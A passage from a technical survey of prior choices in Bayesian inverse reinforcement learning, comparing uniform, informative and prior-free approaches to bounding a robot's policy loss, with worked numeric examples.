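With three features and draws of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.45, the second step gives −1.609, 0.511 and −0.105. Dividing these by the sum of their absolute values, 2.226, gives weights of −0.723, 0.230 and −0.047. The method works because the joint density of the Laplace draws depends only on the sum of their absolute values. All vectors with the same sum are equally likely, and the division changes only the sum.

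Drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and then dividing by the sum of the absolute weights favours vectors whose weights have similar magnitudes, because a cube extends furthest towards its corners. With eight features, the density at eight equal magnitudes is 8⁸ (nearly 17 million) times the density at a vector with all its weight on one feature.

### The mixing theorem

A Markov chain gives reliable samples only after it has run long enough for its starting point to have little effect, and proofs of how long that takes are rare. Ramachandran and Amir prove a bound for their sampler, PolicyWalk, under a uniform prior. Their result covers a task with N states and a prior that is uniform over the cube in which every state's reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax. If Rmax is O(1/N), meaning that it shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, PolicyWalk comes within an error ε of the posterior in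 O(N² log(1/ε)) steps.

The proof relies on a result by Applegate and Kannan about functions whose logarithm is nearly concave, which means roughly that they have no deep valleys where a chain could get stuck. For a fixed policy, Q-values are linear in the rewards. The optimal Q-value is the largest of many such linear functions, so it curves the wrong way, but inside a small cube it cannot stray far from a straight line. Ramachandran and Amir bound the departure from concavity by

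2cN·Rmax / (1 − γ)

where c is the confidence parameter and γ the discount factor. The number of steps grows with the exponential of twice this quantity. Keeping Rmax proportional to 1/N stops the quantity from growing with the number of states.

Ramachandran and Amir say the condition is not really a restriction, because one can multiply the rewards by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But the rescaling does affect the inference, because multiplying rewards by N changes the likelihood in the same way as multiplying c by N. In a grid with 81 cells, sampling rewards of up to 1/81 with c = 100 is equivalent to sampling rewards of up to 1 with c ≈ 1.2, which describes a far less reliable demonstrator.

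The theorem's hidden constant is also enormous. With c at 100, a discount factor of 0.9 and Rmax at 1/N, the departure from concavity could be as large as 2,000, and the step count contains a factor of e⁴⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 1,700 digits. Real chains may mix much faster than this. The theorem describes how the running time grows with the number of states, but it doesn't guarantee that 10,000 steps are enough.

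The rapid-mixing guarantee, which Trinh and colleagues cite as a reason to trust their samples, is proved for a cube of state rewards. It does not cover their sampler, whose weights lie on a sphere, or Brown and Niekum's, whose weights lie on the surface where absolute values sum to one. The better evidence for these samplers is how often the resulting bounds were correct in tests.

The argument also applies to Gaussian and Laplacian priors. The logarithms of their densities are concave, so multiplying the likelihood by either density moves the result no further from log-concavity, and the same proof gives a polynomial number of steps for a fixed prior width. The proof does not carry over to the Beta prior that Ramachandran and Amir suggest for planning tasks, which has peaks at both ends of the range. Ease of sampling is therefore a reason to prefer a uniform prior to a two-peaked one, but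 it gives little reason to prefer a uniform prior to a Gaussian.

In newer methods, a Gaussian prior is more convenient than a uniform one. Bajgar and colleagues regard Markov chain sampling as poorly suited to problems with many dimensions, and their 2026 method fits a Gaussian approximation to the posterior instead. The fitting penalises divergence from the prior. This penalty has an exact formula for a Gaussian prior in a small task, but it would be infinite for a uniform prior on a bounded range, because a Gaussian always puts some probability outside the range.

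### Older algorithms with an unstated uniform prior

Precedent also supports a uniform prior, because some earlier algorithms used one implicitly. Choi and Kim looked at five algorithms that other researchers had published between 2000 and 2008 without presenting them as Bayesian. Each algorithm scores how well a reward function fits the demonstrations, and some add a penalty on the reward function itself. Choi and Kim read the score as the logarithm of a likelihood and the penalty as the logarithm of a prior. On this reading, each algorithm finds the most probable reward function under a posterior, and the prior is uniform if there is no penalty.

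| Algorithm | How it scores a reward function | Implied prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled runs | Demonstrator's return minus the best possible return | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss term | The same difference, in some versions squared | Gaussian |
| Multiplicative weights | The feature on which the learned policy compares worst with the demonstrator | Uniform |
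| Policy matching | Squared difference between the implied and the observed policy, counted negatively | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | Log-probability of the demonstrations | Uniform |

(The last algorithm applies maximum entropy to the demonstrator's behaviour, which is separate from using it to choose a prior over rewards.)

Four of the five thus imply a uniform prior. Any objection to the flat prior in Brown and Niekum's bound also applies to much of the earlier literature, where the assumption is unstated. Not all earlier methods imply a uniform prior, however. Ramachandran and Amir showed that another algorithm by Ng and Russell, for cases where the observer knows the whole optimal policy, corresponds to a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero.

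The precedent gives limited support for a uniform prior in a safety bound, because Choi and Kim's equivalence concerns only the most probable reward function, the peak of the posterior. A Value at Risk depends on the shape of the rest of the posterior, and the success of these algorithms is little evidence that this shape is right.

### A chain of five states

Choi and Kim also built an example in which a uniform prior leads to the wrong policy. It has five states in a row, s1 to s5. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to s1. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 0.1 in s1, 1 in s5 and 0 in between, so the first action is best in every state.

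An observer knows that the three middle rewards are 0 and that the other two lie between 0 and 1, and sees the demonstrator take the best action in every state. Under a uniform prior, the most probable reward function leads to the right policy, but the optimal policy for the posterior mean wrongly returns to s1 from both s1 and s2. Gaussian priors centred on the true rewards only partly fix this, because the mean still gives the wrong action in s1.

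Choi and Kim attribute this to the posterior mean averaging over every reward function, including the many that do not fit the demonstrations. Suppose an agent stays put when a move would take it off either end of the chain. Moving right is then the best action in every state only if the reward in s1 is less than about 0.26 times the reward in s5, which is true for 13% of the possible pairs of rewards. The prior mean, with both rewards at 0.5, is far outside that region, and the softmax likelihood leaves some probability on the other 87%.

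If the observer assumed a flawless demonstrator, the posterior would be confined to the 13%. That region is convex because linear inequalities define it, so the posterior mean would also lie inside it and give the right policy. The error therefore comes from combining a wide flat prior with a likelihood that allows for mistakes. It can also occur with other priors. In a simulated car race with Gaussian priors, a policy based on the posterior mean took 33.0 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 24.8 for one based on the most probable reward function and 20.4 for the expert.

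Defenders of the uniform prior can reply that Brown and Niekum's bound uses the whole posterior instead of averaging the rewards. It computes a loss for each sampled reward function and takes a high quantile of those losses. If the faulty policy starts in s1, it stays there forever and earns 0.1 per step, for a return of 1.0. The best policy earns 2.14, so the true loss is 1.14. With a uniform prior and a demonstrator assumed to be flawless, the faulty policy's 0.95 Value at Risk is 1.45, which is above the true loss.

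The reply depends on how much the observer has learned from the demonstrations. When c is 0, the observer learns nothing, so the posterior equals the uniform prior and the Value at Risk is only 0.71. The faulty policy is optimal, and so has zero loss, for 87% of the reward pairs. These zero losses pull the quantile below the true loss, so a uniform prior alone is not cautious in this chain.

### Averaging over every compatible reward

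Lazzati and Metelli defend averaging for an observer who must carry a demonstrator's behaviour over to a new environment with no information beyond the demonstrations. They argue that picking any one compatible reward function is too optimistic, and that guarding against the worst one can be too cautious and hard to compute. They choose the policy with the smallest average loss over a bounded set of compatible rewards. As in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about the posterior mean, this amounts to planning with the average reward function, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid.

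Lazzati and Metelli also derive formulas for the centroid, so computing it doesn't require a Markov chain. If the demonstrator is optimal, the rescaled centroid gives a reward of 1 to the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions there. If the demonstrator follows the softmax model, an action's reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability and that of the most probable action. Two actions chosen with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 thus get rewards of 0 and −1.39. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in the original environment, the best policy for the centroid is also optimal under the true reward if the model of the demonstrator is right and the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. Under those conditions, the mistake in the five-state chain cannot happen.

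They reject the uniform prior on a cube of rewards because it makes some policies more probable than others. Their prior is instead uniform over rewards whose values and advantages stay within fixed limits. (An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state.) They do not claim that real reward functions follow their prior, and use it only to give all the relevant policies equal weight. This is still an argument from indifference, applied to policies instead of rewards.

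## The case for priors that carry domain knowledge

People who commission a robot usually know more about its task than the range of the rewards. They know that most of a building's floor is unimportant, that two similar patches probably deserve similar treatment, and that the demonstrator they hired is competent. A uniform prior leaves out this knowledge, so the robot has to learn it from demonstrations, which are expensive. For instance, if the prior treats each patch's reward as independent, a robot that learns one wet patch is dangerous has little reason to avoid the next one.

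Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for priors that carry domain knowledge by comparison with people. A person can often work out what a stranger is trying to do from one or two examples, because they have spent years watching others do similar things. A household robot may have a different goal every day, but it should nearly always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people. Only a tiny fraction of possible reward functions make sense in a home, and a good prior puts most of its probability on those.

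The table lists the main families of informative prior and gives each density up to a constant. In the formulas, r is the reward of one state and R is the list of rewards for all states.

| Prior | Density | Belief | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/2σ²) for each state | Most rewards are near zero | Crossing mostly unremarkable ground |
| Laplacian | exp(−∣r∣/σ) for each state | Most rewards are very near zero and a few are large | Avoiding rare hazards |
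| Beta | 1/√(r(Rmax − r)) for each state | Rewards are either low or high | Planning a route to goals |
| Dirichlet | Product of R(s)^(a − 1), with rewards that sum to 1 | A few states hold most of the reward, if a is small | Finding prizes in a maze |
| Ising | exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)) | Neighbouring states have similar rewards | Adventure games |
| Gaussian process | exp(−½ RᵀK⁻¹R) | States with similar features have similar rewards | Driving in traffic |
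| Near-optimality | exp(−cε) for a shortfall of ε | The demonstrator is rarely far from the best policy | Learning from fallible experts |
| Hierarchical | ∫ P(ψ) Π P(Rₘ given ψ) dψ | Related tasks have related rewards | Several chores or several teachers |

### A few states that matter

Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or Laplacian prior for tasks in which most states have negligible rewards, which they think is true of many real problems. The main difference is that large rewards are more likely under the Laplacian. If both priors have the same standard deviation, a reward more than three standard deviations from zero has a probability of 1.4% under the Laplacian and 0.3% under the Gaussian. The Laplacian also has a sharper peak at zero, so it suits a task with many irrelevant states and a few that matter a great deal.

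For planning problems, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range, to reflect the expectation that most states have low rewards and a few goal states have high ones. The formula does not quite match this description because it is symmetric. It puts 20% of the probability in the top tenth of the range, which in a grid of 81 cells means about 17 goals with rewards near the maximum. A Beta distribution with parameters of 0.1 and 0.9 would fit the stated belief better, because it still peaks at both ends but its average reward is a tenth of the maximum.

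Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, replaced an independent Beta prior for each state with a Dirichlet prior, which treats reward as a fixed total divided among the states. Fixing the total prevents the scale of the rewards from trading off against the confidence parameter c. But a Dirichlet prior doesn't allow negative rewards, so it can represent a hazard only as a state with less reward than others.

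### A correct prior in grid worlds

Choi and Kim compared a uniform prior with an informative prior that was exactly right. They divided square grids into regions, gave each region its own feature, and drew the true feature weights from a Gaussian centred at zero. They then ran Ramachandran and Amir's method twice on the same demonstrations (ten runs of 50 steps each), once with a uniform prior and once with the Gaussian that had generated the weights. The weight error below is the distance between the true and estimated weights, and the policy loss is that of the best policy for the posterior mean.

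| Grid | Features | Weight error, uniform | Weight error, Gaussian | Policy loss, uniform | Policy loss, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24 | 36 | 3.27 | 0.86 | 1.38 | 2.21 |
| 32×32 | 64 | 3.78 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 24×24 | 144 | 5.67 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 32×32 | 256 | 7.89 | 1.71 | 2.24 | 0.90 |

The correct prior reduced the weight error by about three quarters at every size. Policy loss, which matters more for safety, rose with 36 and 64 features and fell with 144 and 256. These are averages over ten sets of demonstrations, reported without margins of error, so the two increases could be due to chance. They may also reflect the weakness that the posterior mean showed in Choi and Kim's five-state chain. When Choi and Kim used the most probable reward function instead of the mean, the Gaussian prior gave a lower policy loss at five of six sizes. With 1,024 features, the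 loss fell from 2.17 to 0.87. It rose only with 36 features, from 0.13 to 0.16.

Much of the improvement in weight error may have come from scale alone. With the Gaussian prior, the most probable weights had errors of 2.40 with 576 features and 3.17 with 1,024. Choi and Kim give the variance of the true weights as 0.1. If 0.1 was instead the standard deviation, guessing zero for every weight, without using the demonstrations, would have given errors of about 2.4 and 3.2. If 0.1 was the variance, the same guess would have given errors of 7.6 and 10.1, and it would be surprising that over a thousand weights could be estimated so precisely from 500 recorded actions. Maximum margin planning, an older algorithm, had almost the same weight errors, 2.38 and 3.17, but its policies lost 13.72 and 8.87. Estimated weights can evidently be close to the true ones in distance and still lead to bad decisions.

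The policy results are therefore better evidence for the informative prior, and they favour it most when there are many features and few demonstrations. This fits the general argument, because a prior should help most when data are scarce.

Choi and Kim's car race, mentioned earlier, used a prior that a designer could plausibly write down. They assumed that the driver wanted to reach the finish but did not know how the driver felt about speed or leaving the track, so they centred the prior at 1 for the goal's weight and at 0 for the other four weights, each with a variance of 1. The fast driver's true weight for high speed was 0.10, but the posterior mean was 0.32 and the weight in the most probable reward function was 0.29. Despite including information about the goal, the prior did little to keep the speed estimate down, because its standard deviation of 1 was ten times the true weight.

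### Neighbouring and similar states

The priors so far treat each state or feature separately, apart from the Dirichlet's fixed total. Ramachandran and Amir's Ising prior links the rewards of neighbouring states. They borrowed it from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. J controls how strongly neighbours affect each other, and H shifts all the rewards up or down. With the minus signs in their formula, neighbours tend to be alike only if J is negative. For example, if two neighbouring states can only have rewards of −1 or 1, their rewards match 73% of the time when J is −0.5 and H is 0. The rewards must have a bounded range, or the density would grow without limit as two neighbours' rewards increased together.

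They tested this prior on adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no facts describes each state, including the agent's position and whether it has a key. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact. Neighbours tend to have similar rewards because many facts are irrelevant at any given moment. For instance, once the agent has picked up the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked.

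Ramachandran and Amir generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. In games with 10 to 1,000 states, the Ising prior estimated the rewards significantly better than uniform and Gaussian priors. They counted the Gaussian among the "uninformed" priors, which is fair here because it contains no knowledge of dungeons. The experiment supports using structured priors, but it measured reward error, which was an unreliable guide to policy loss in the grid worlds.

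An Ising prior needs a list of which states are neighbours. A Gaussian process instead uses the features of states to decide how similar their rewards should be, even if the states are far apart on the map. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, calculate the prior covariance between the rewards of states i and j as

K(i, j) = v exp(−½ Σ λₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²)

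where xᵢₖ is the value of feature k in state i, v is the overall variance and λₖ is the relevance of that feature. If λₖ is 1 and two states differ by 0.5 on feature k alone, their rewards have a correlation of 0.88. At a difference of 3 it is 0.01. If λₖ is 0, the feature has no effect on the reward. The algorithm learns the relevances from the demonstrations, with a penalty that favours small ones, so the designer does not have to know in advance which features matter. The reward can be any smooth function of the features, not just a weighted sum.

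Levine and colleagues tested the method on 32×32 grids scattered with coloured objects. A cell was good if it was within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, bad if it was near only the first colour, and neutral otherwise. The other colours were irrelevant to the reward. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the method consistently found reward functions whose policies did as well as those for the true reward, and adding irrelevant colours did not change this. A Laplacian prior improved a competing linear method, but no weighted sum of the features could express the rule about two colours.

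Levine and colleagues also used a simulated highway where the driver wanted to go as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when near the police. On the training highways with discrete features, the Gaussian process did only slightly better than other methods. It did much better on new highways, even when the demonstrations came from people. They point out that they chose tasks that were hard for linear methods, and that a linear method should do about as well when someone already knows the right features. Still, the transfer to new highways suggests that the prior led the algorithm to the right reason for slowing down.

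Smoothness can also be the wrong assumption. If the reward drops suddenly at the edge of a cliff, the standard formula blurs the edge, so Levine and colleagues developed a second version that allows rapid changes in part of a feature's range. The 2025 review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* still presents the Gaussian process as a way to do Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

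### Knowledge about the demonstrator

Designers often know more about the demonstrator than about the reward. A hospital may not know what penalty to assign to jolting a patient, but it knows whether its demonstrators are experienced nurses or students. Brown and Niekum's trouble with a badly chosen c suggests that this knowledge is worth using. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's earlier paper, *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treats c as unknown and gives it a gamma prior, with a density proportional to c^(k − 1) exp(−c/θ). With k = 2 and θ = 5, the average c is 10, and c lies between 1 and 30 with about 97% probability. The method then infers c along with the rewards from the demonstrations.

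In that paper's experiments with random tasks and mazes, the policies inferred this way beat the demonstrator's policy, even when the demonstrator was nearly perfect. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method did not on average improve on the demonstrator, and the paper suggests that the method's "very restrictive and somewhat ad hoc prior" was responsible. The comparison does not isolate the prior, though, because the paper's version of the 2007 method also differed in its likelihood, which was the exponential of the summed Q-values without the softmax's denominator. The true rewards also came from the same Beta distribution that the new method assumed, which gave the new method an advantage.

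*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* uses an exponential prior for a related parameter, which assumes that demonstrators are mostly confident but occasionally inconsistent. It also mentions that researchers with data on people's altruism could replace its uniform prior with a Gaussian centred on selfishness.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf later found the softmax itself awkward and hard to justify. They argue that it is more natural to state a belief about the most that the demonstrator's policy loses, from any state, compared with the best policy. With an exponential prior, the probability that this loss is less than ε is 1 − exp(−cε). Given ε, they assign equal weight to every reward function under which the demonstrator's policy loses less than ε.

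In the six-cell grid, for example, suppose the observer sets c to 5 and knows that the demonstrator always takes the detour and acts well elsewhere. The detour is optimal if red is a nuisance or a hazard, and loses 0.154 if red is harmless.

1. The prior probability that ε is below 0.154 is 1 − exp(−5 × 0.154) = 53.7%. In that case, only nuisance and hazard are possible, and each gets half.
2. With the remaining 46.3%, all three candidates are possible, and each gets a third.
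3. Adding the two parts gives 15.4% for harmless and 42.3% each for nuisance and hazard.

The softmax calculation gave 14.9%, 38.2% and 46.9%. It gave more probability to the hazard than to the nuisance because the softmax makes mistakes that lose more reward less likely. The near-optimality prior treats the two alike, since the demonstrator's policy is optimal under both. A designer's choice between these models therefore affects how much probability the worst outcome receives.

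This approach also has a more useful sampling guarantee than the mixing theorem for the uniform prior. For a finite set of reward functions with values between 0 and 1, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove that K sampled policies give an expected error in the value function of at most (2 + ½√ln K) / ((1 − γ)√K). With a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.35, on a scale where values can reach 10.

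### Learning the prior from other tasks

A designer who cannot write down a prior may be able to learn one from demonstrations of related tasks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do this with a hierarchical prior, which assumes that each task's reward function comes from a common distribution with unknown parameters (ψ in the table) and places a further prior on those parameters. Every demonstration gives some information about the common distribution, which then serves as the prior for each task. If a robot has learned ten chores in which almost all the reward was in one or two states, its prior for the next chore will favor reward functions with the same pattern.

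Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested their hierarchical model on random tasks with one 50-step demonstration each. It produced better policies than a model that ignored the differences between tasks, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. The simpler model slowly got worse because it assumed all the demonstrators wanted the same thing. Since the tasks were generated from the hierarchical model, the results show what the method can gain when its assumption is true.

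Xu and colleagues learned a prior over reward functions represented by neural networks, which map images to rewards. Their procedure searches for a good starting point for the network's parameters.

1. Take a training task and divide its demonstrations into two sets.
2. Begin with the shared starting parameters and adjust them slightly to fit one set.
3. Check how well the adjusted reward function explains the other set.
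4. Change the starting parameters to improve this result, and repeat with many tasks.

For a new task, the learner adjusts its parameters in a few steps from the starting point to fit the new demonstrations. Stopping early keeps the parameters close to that point. When the log-likelihood is quadratic, this is equivalent to finding the most probable parameters under a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point. For a deep network, it is only a rough approximation, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

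Xu and colleagues tested a learned prior in simulated houses, where an agent had to reach a place or fetch an object. With five demonstrations, the agent succeeded in 52.3% of new fetching tasks, compared with 42.4% using a reward function trained from scratch. The figures for reaching a place were 90.7% and 87.9%. The paper gives overall rates of 77.3% and 65.4%, but the mix of tasks implied by its other results would make the learned prior's overall rate about 72%. The gain over training from scratch would then be about 6 percentage points instead of 12, with most of it coming from the harder fetching tasks.

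In a separate navigation game, training from scratch caught up once the learner had 20 or more demonstrations. Experience from other tasks could also lower success. When Xu and colleagues trained one reward function to fit all the earlier house tasks on average and then adjusted it to a new task, overall success was 60.8%, compared with 65.4% when training from scratch. The earlier demonstrations helped only when training prepared the network to adapt.

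### Priors from language models

Researchers also use language models to supply knowledge that a designer would otherwise encode by hand. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, begin with a complete reward function, r₀, and learn a correction to it from preferences between short recordings. One source of r₀ is GPT-5, which writes five reward functions in code from a description of the task, and they keep the one that works best. Their derivation assumes a Gaussian prior centred on r₀, so a large correction needs strong evidence.

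Their program limits each correction to between −1 and 1 and drops the Gaussian penalty, which makes the implied prior more like a uniform one on a box around r₀. The language model determines where the box is, so a uniform density can carry a great deal of domain knowledge through its range.

In simulated robot-arm tasks, the prior written by GPT-5 led to the highest success rates and the fastest learning. It also helped when some of the feedback was wrong. On a button-pressing task in which 10% of the preferences were wrong, the success rate was 91.3% with this prior and 16.0% for the same learning algorithm without one. With 15% wrong, the rates fell to 48.7% and 2.3%. But on a task of making a four-legged robot walk, the language model's reward led to slower learning than a simple handwritten reward for staying upright. Cao and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to write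 rewards for this kind of movement.

Simple human knowledge also helped a physical robot pick up an object and carry it to a target. The prior rewarded moving the hand closer to the object. After 600,000 steps of simulated training, the robot succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 0% for the method without a prior.

A more modest use of language models is to ask them which features matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a person who teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup but pays little attention to how close it gets to people. Under a standard posterior, this carelessness would count as evidence that distance from people is unimportant. Merker and colleagues approximate the posterior from the demonstrations with a Gaussian, then adjust it according to how well the person taught each feature.

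- For well-taught features, they keep the estimates and their uncertainty.
- For relevant features that the person neglected, they set the average weight to zero and make the density flat, so that later answers determine the weight.
- For irrelevant features, they concentrate the weight near zero.

An earlier method identifies the neglected features from how much each feature varies in the demonstrations. GPT-5.2 identifies the irrelevant ones by voting ten times on each feature. If eight of the ten votes are that an apple on the table is irrelevant, the prior pulls that feature's weight towards zero with 80% of the precision typical of a well-taught feature. The robot then asks the person to choose between pairs of movements, selecting the pairs that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

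Merker and colleagues simulated 20 combinations of scenes and neglected features and measured the true reward of the movements that the robot ranked highest. After five questions, the modified prior was 13.0% better than the standard method, which combined the original demonstrations with a uniform prior. After ten questions, it was 11.3% better, and the largest gain in a single case was 30.8%. A version that only marked the irrelevant features also improved on the standard method, but by less. Most of the gain seems to have come from discarding what the demonstrations suggested about the neglected features. This corrects a fault in the likelihood, which assumed that the person paid equal attention to everything.

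In a study with 12 people, the modified prior again led to significantly better rewards, although here Merker and colleagues specified which features had been neglected. When the system had to identify the neglected features itself, if it wrongly included a well-taught one, it reset a correct weight to zero, and the robot made worse choices until the person's answers restored the lost information.

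Other recent methods use language without calculating a posterior. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a person's instructions to identify which parts of a scene matter and ignores the rest, so it needs fewer demonstrations. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes reward functions as computer programs and repeatedly revises them to fit expert demonstrations. The model's training makes it more likely to write some programs than others, which acts as an implicit prior. People can read and check the resulting program, but the method gives no distribution from which to calculate a Value at Risk.

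### When the prior is confidently wrong

The main objection is that an informative prior may be both precise and wrong. The observer who was nearly sure that red flooring was safe would have such a prior if red were a hazard. Someone who believes a task is familiar may miss the one important difference from earlier tasks, and a language model's description of a task may leave out a local danger.

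Data can correct a bad prior if there is enough of it. Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a handwritten reward function, so that it rewarded the opposite of what the task required, and their method still reached a 100% success rate. The part that corrected the reward took the prior reward as input and learned that lower values went with preferred behaviour. But the learner received 50 preferences every 5,000 training steps. A hospital that wants a bound after one or two demonstrations cannot count on this much correction.

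Success rates also don't test whether a safety bound holds. Most of the experiments above score an estimated reward function or the resulting policy, both of which depend mainly on the centre of the posterior. Levine and colleagues, for example, use only the mean of their Gaussian process. They note that its uncertainty about unfamiliar states could support a more conservative policy, but leave this to future work. A Value at Risk bound depends on the tail of the posterior, and two priors with the same centre and spread can have different tails.

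The six-cell grid shows how much the prior's tail affects the bound. Suppose the red weight has a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred at zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a flawless demonstrator takes the detour. The short route's 0.95 Value at Risk is then 0.79 under the Gaussian and 0.95 under the Laplacian, compared with 1.56 under the uniform prior from −2 to 2. If the true weight is −0.5, the loss is 0.30, so all three bounds hold and the two informative priors give much tighter ones. If the true weight is −1.5, the loss is 1.20 and only the uniform prior's bound holds.

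Designers can protect themselves by mixing an informative prior with a vaguer one, a method already used in clinical trials. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) applies this idea to language models that learn a task from examples in their prompts, and measures how many examples a written description is worth. If the description might be irrelevant, its worth is limited, however specific it is. For example, if the vague prior has a variance of 1 and there is a 10% chance that the description is irrelevant, the variance of the mixture is at least 0.1, even if the description would otherwise settle the answer exactly. Designers should therefore consider how likely a source is to be wrong about the task, as well as how precise it is.

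For the observer who thought red flooring was safe, a mixture of 80% of the original prior and 20% of the equal one raises the hazard's prior probability from 1% to 7.5%. After the demonstrator moves "up", its posterior probability is 13.9% instead of 2%, and the bound rises from 0.30 to 1.65. The move also raises the weight on the equal prior from 20% to 26%, because that prior gave the move a higher probability. If the flooring is safe, this protection makes the bound far looser than the observer needed.

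## The case for bounds that do not rest on one prior

Nobody can check a prior over one demonstrator's reward function. The red flooring is either dangerous or not, and finding out later does not show whether 1% or 10% was the right probability. The observer who chose 1% got a bound of 0.30 on a loss that could be 1.65. A hospital that relies on such a bound makes its patients' safety depend on somebody's opinion about the flooring. The case for doing without a prior is that a guarantee should hold for every reward function the demonstrator might have.

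The 0.95 quantile level in Brown and Niekum's bound is a share of the posterior, whereas the 95% in a bound without a prior refers to the demonstrations. If the demonstrator repeated the task to produce many data sets, the bound without a prior would fall below the true loss for at most 5% of them, whatever the true reward function is.

### The largest gap in feature counts

Brown and Niekum derive the simplest bound of this kind as a baseline for their own. If the demonstrator is optimal, a robot's policy loss is

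w · (μ(demonstrator) − μ(robot)),

where μ again stands for expected feature counts. Imagine an adversary who chooses the weights w to make this loss as large as possible, with the absolute values of the weights summing to one. Weight is most damaging on the feature whose counts differ most, so the adversary puts all of it there. The worst possible loss is therefore the largest absolute gap in any feature count. Abbeel and Ng's earlier argument used the square root of the sum of squared gaps, which is never smaller.

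In the six-cell grid, the counts for the demonstrator's detour and the robot's short route differ by 0.9 for red and 0.154 for the goal, so the worst-case bound is 0.9. If red is a hazard, the true loss on the same normalised scale is 0.55. The worst-case bound holds, and it doesn't depend on a prior belief about whether red is safe. The observer who was nearly sure that red was safe would get a bound of 0.20, which is below the true loss.

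This simpler bound needs an optimal demonstrator and complete runs from which to count features. In the driving experiment, it ranked the safe driver last, at 5.51, compared with 4.11 for the driver who tried to hit cars and 1.93 for the driver who ignored them. The bound reaches 5.51 only if the adversary puts all the weight on a lane. An optimal demonstrator who cared only about lanes would not have changed lanes at random, as this one did, so the bound guards against reward functions that the demonstration contradicts.

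### The price of a finite number of demonstrations

In practice, the demonstrator's feature counts are averages over a limited number of runs, not the exact values assumed so far, so a guarantee has to allow for the error. This is usually done with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of independent bounded quantities differs from its expected value by more than a given amount. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) gives the argument for m independent samples of k features.

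1. For one feature, the probability that the average is wrong by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−mε²/2).
2. The probability that at least one of the k averages is wrong by that much is at most k times as large.
3. Setting this total equal to δ and solving for m gives m = 2 ln(2k/δ)/ε².

With eight features, an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires 1,154 samples.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, build a guarantee for a learned policy on the same kind of argument. They treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an adversary picks the feature weights that make it look worst next to the demonstrator. Their algorithm repeatedly shifts weight towards features on which the current policy falls short, plans again, and returns a random mixture of the resulting policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture's value is no more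 than ε below the demonstrator's. If planning is exact, the runs are long and the features are adequate, the guarantee for m demonstrations is

ε = 3/(1 − γ) × √((2/m) ln(2k/δ)).

This requires many more demonstrations than the simple sampling formula. At a discount factor of 0.9, a feature's discounted count can be ten times its value at a single step, which multiplies the required sample by 100. The factor of 3, which leaves room for other errors, multiplies it by another 9. An error of 0.1 therefore requires about 1.04 million demonstrations.

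Brown and Niekum compared this formula with their own bound in the nine-by-nine grid worlds. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for their stated settings (eight features, a discount factor of 0.9 and δ = 0.05).

| Demonstrations | 0.95 Value at Risk bound | Hoeffding-style bound, as printed | Hoeffding-style bound, from the stated settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 | 101.9 |
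| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 | 45.6 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 | 34.0 |

The printed figures appear to contain a mistake, because they match a discount factor of 0.95 and a δ of 0.95 rather than the stated settings. With the stated settings, the Hoeffding-style bound would reach 0.94 after about 11,800 demonstrations, not the 23,146 that Brown and Niekum give. The corrected bound is still too loose to use. It needs 104 demonstrations to fall below 10, the most that any policy in these worlds can lose, so a hospital that relied on it would reject every robot, including the good ones.

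Syed and Schapire's guarantee also depends on assumptions. Someone must supply the features, and the error grows if no weighted sum of them fits the true reward. The weights must add up to one, and the user must either know whether each feature is good or bad or list every feature twice with opposite signs. The guarantee covers only the policy their algorithm returns, though Syed and Schapire believe the same sample size works for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The guarantee compares the returned policy with the demonstrator's, so it limits the policy loss only if the demonstrator is optimal.

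Knowing the signs of the weights can be useful domain knowledge, and it requires no probabilities. If a policy collects more of every good feature and less of every bad one than the demonstrator does, it is better under any weights with those signs. The algorithm can then outperform the demonstrator without knowing the weights' magnitudes.

### Every reward function that fits

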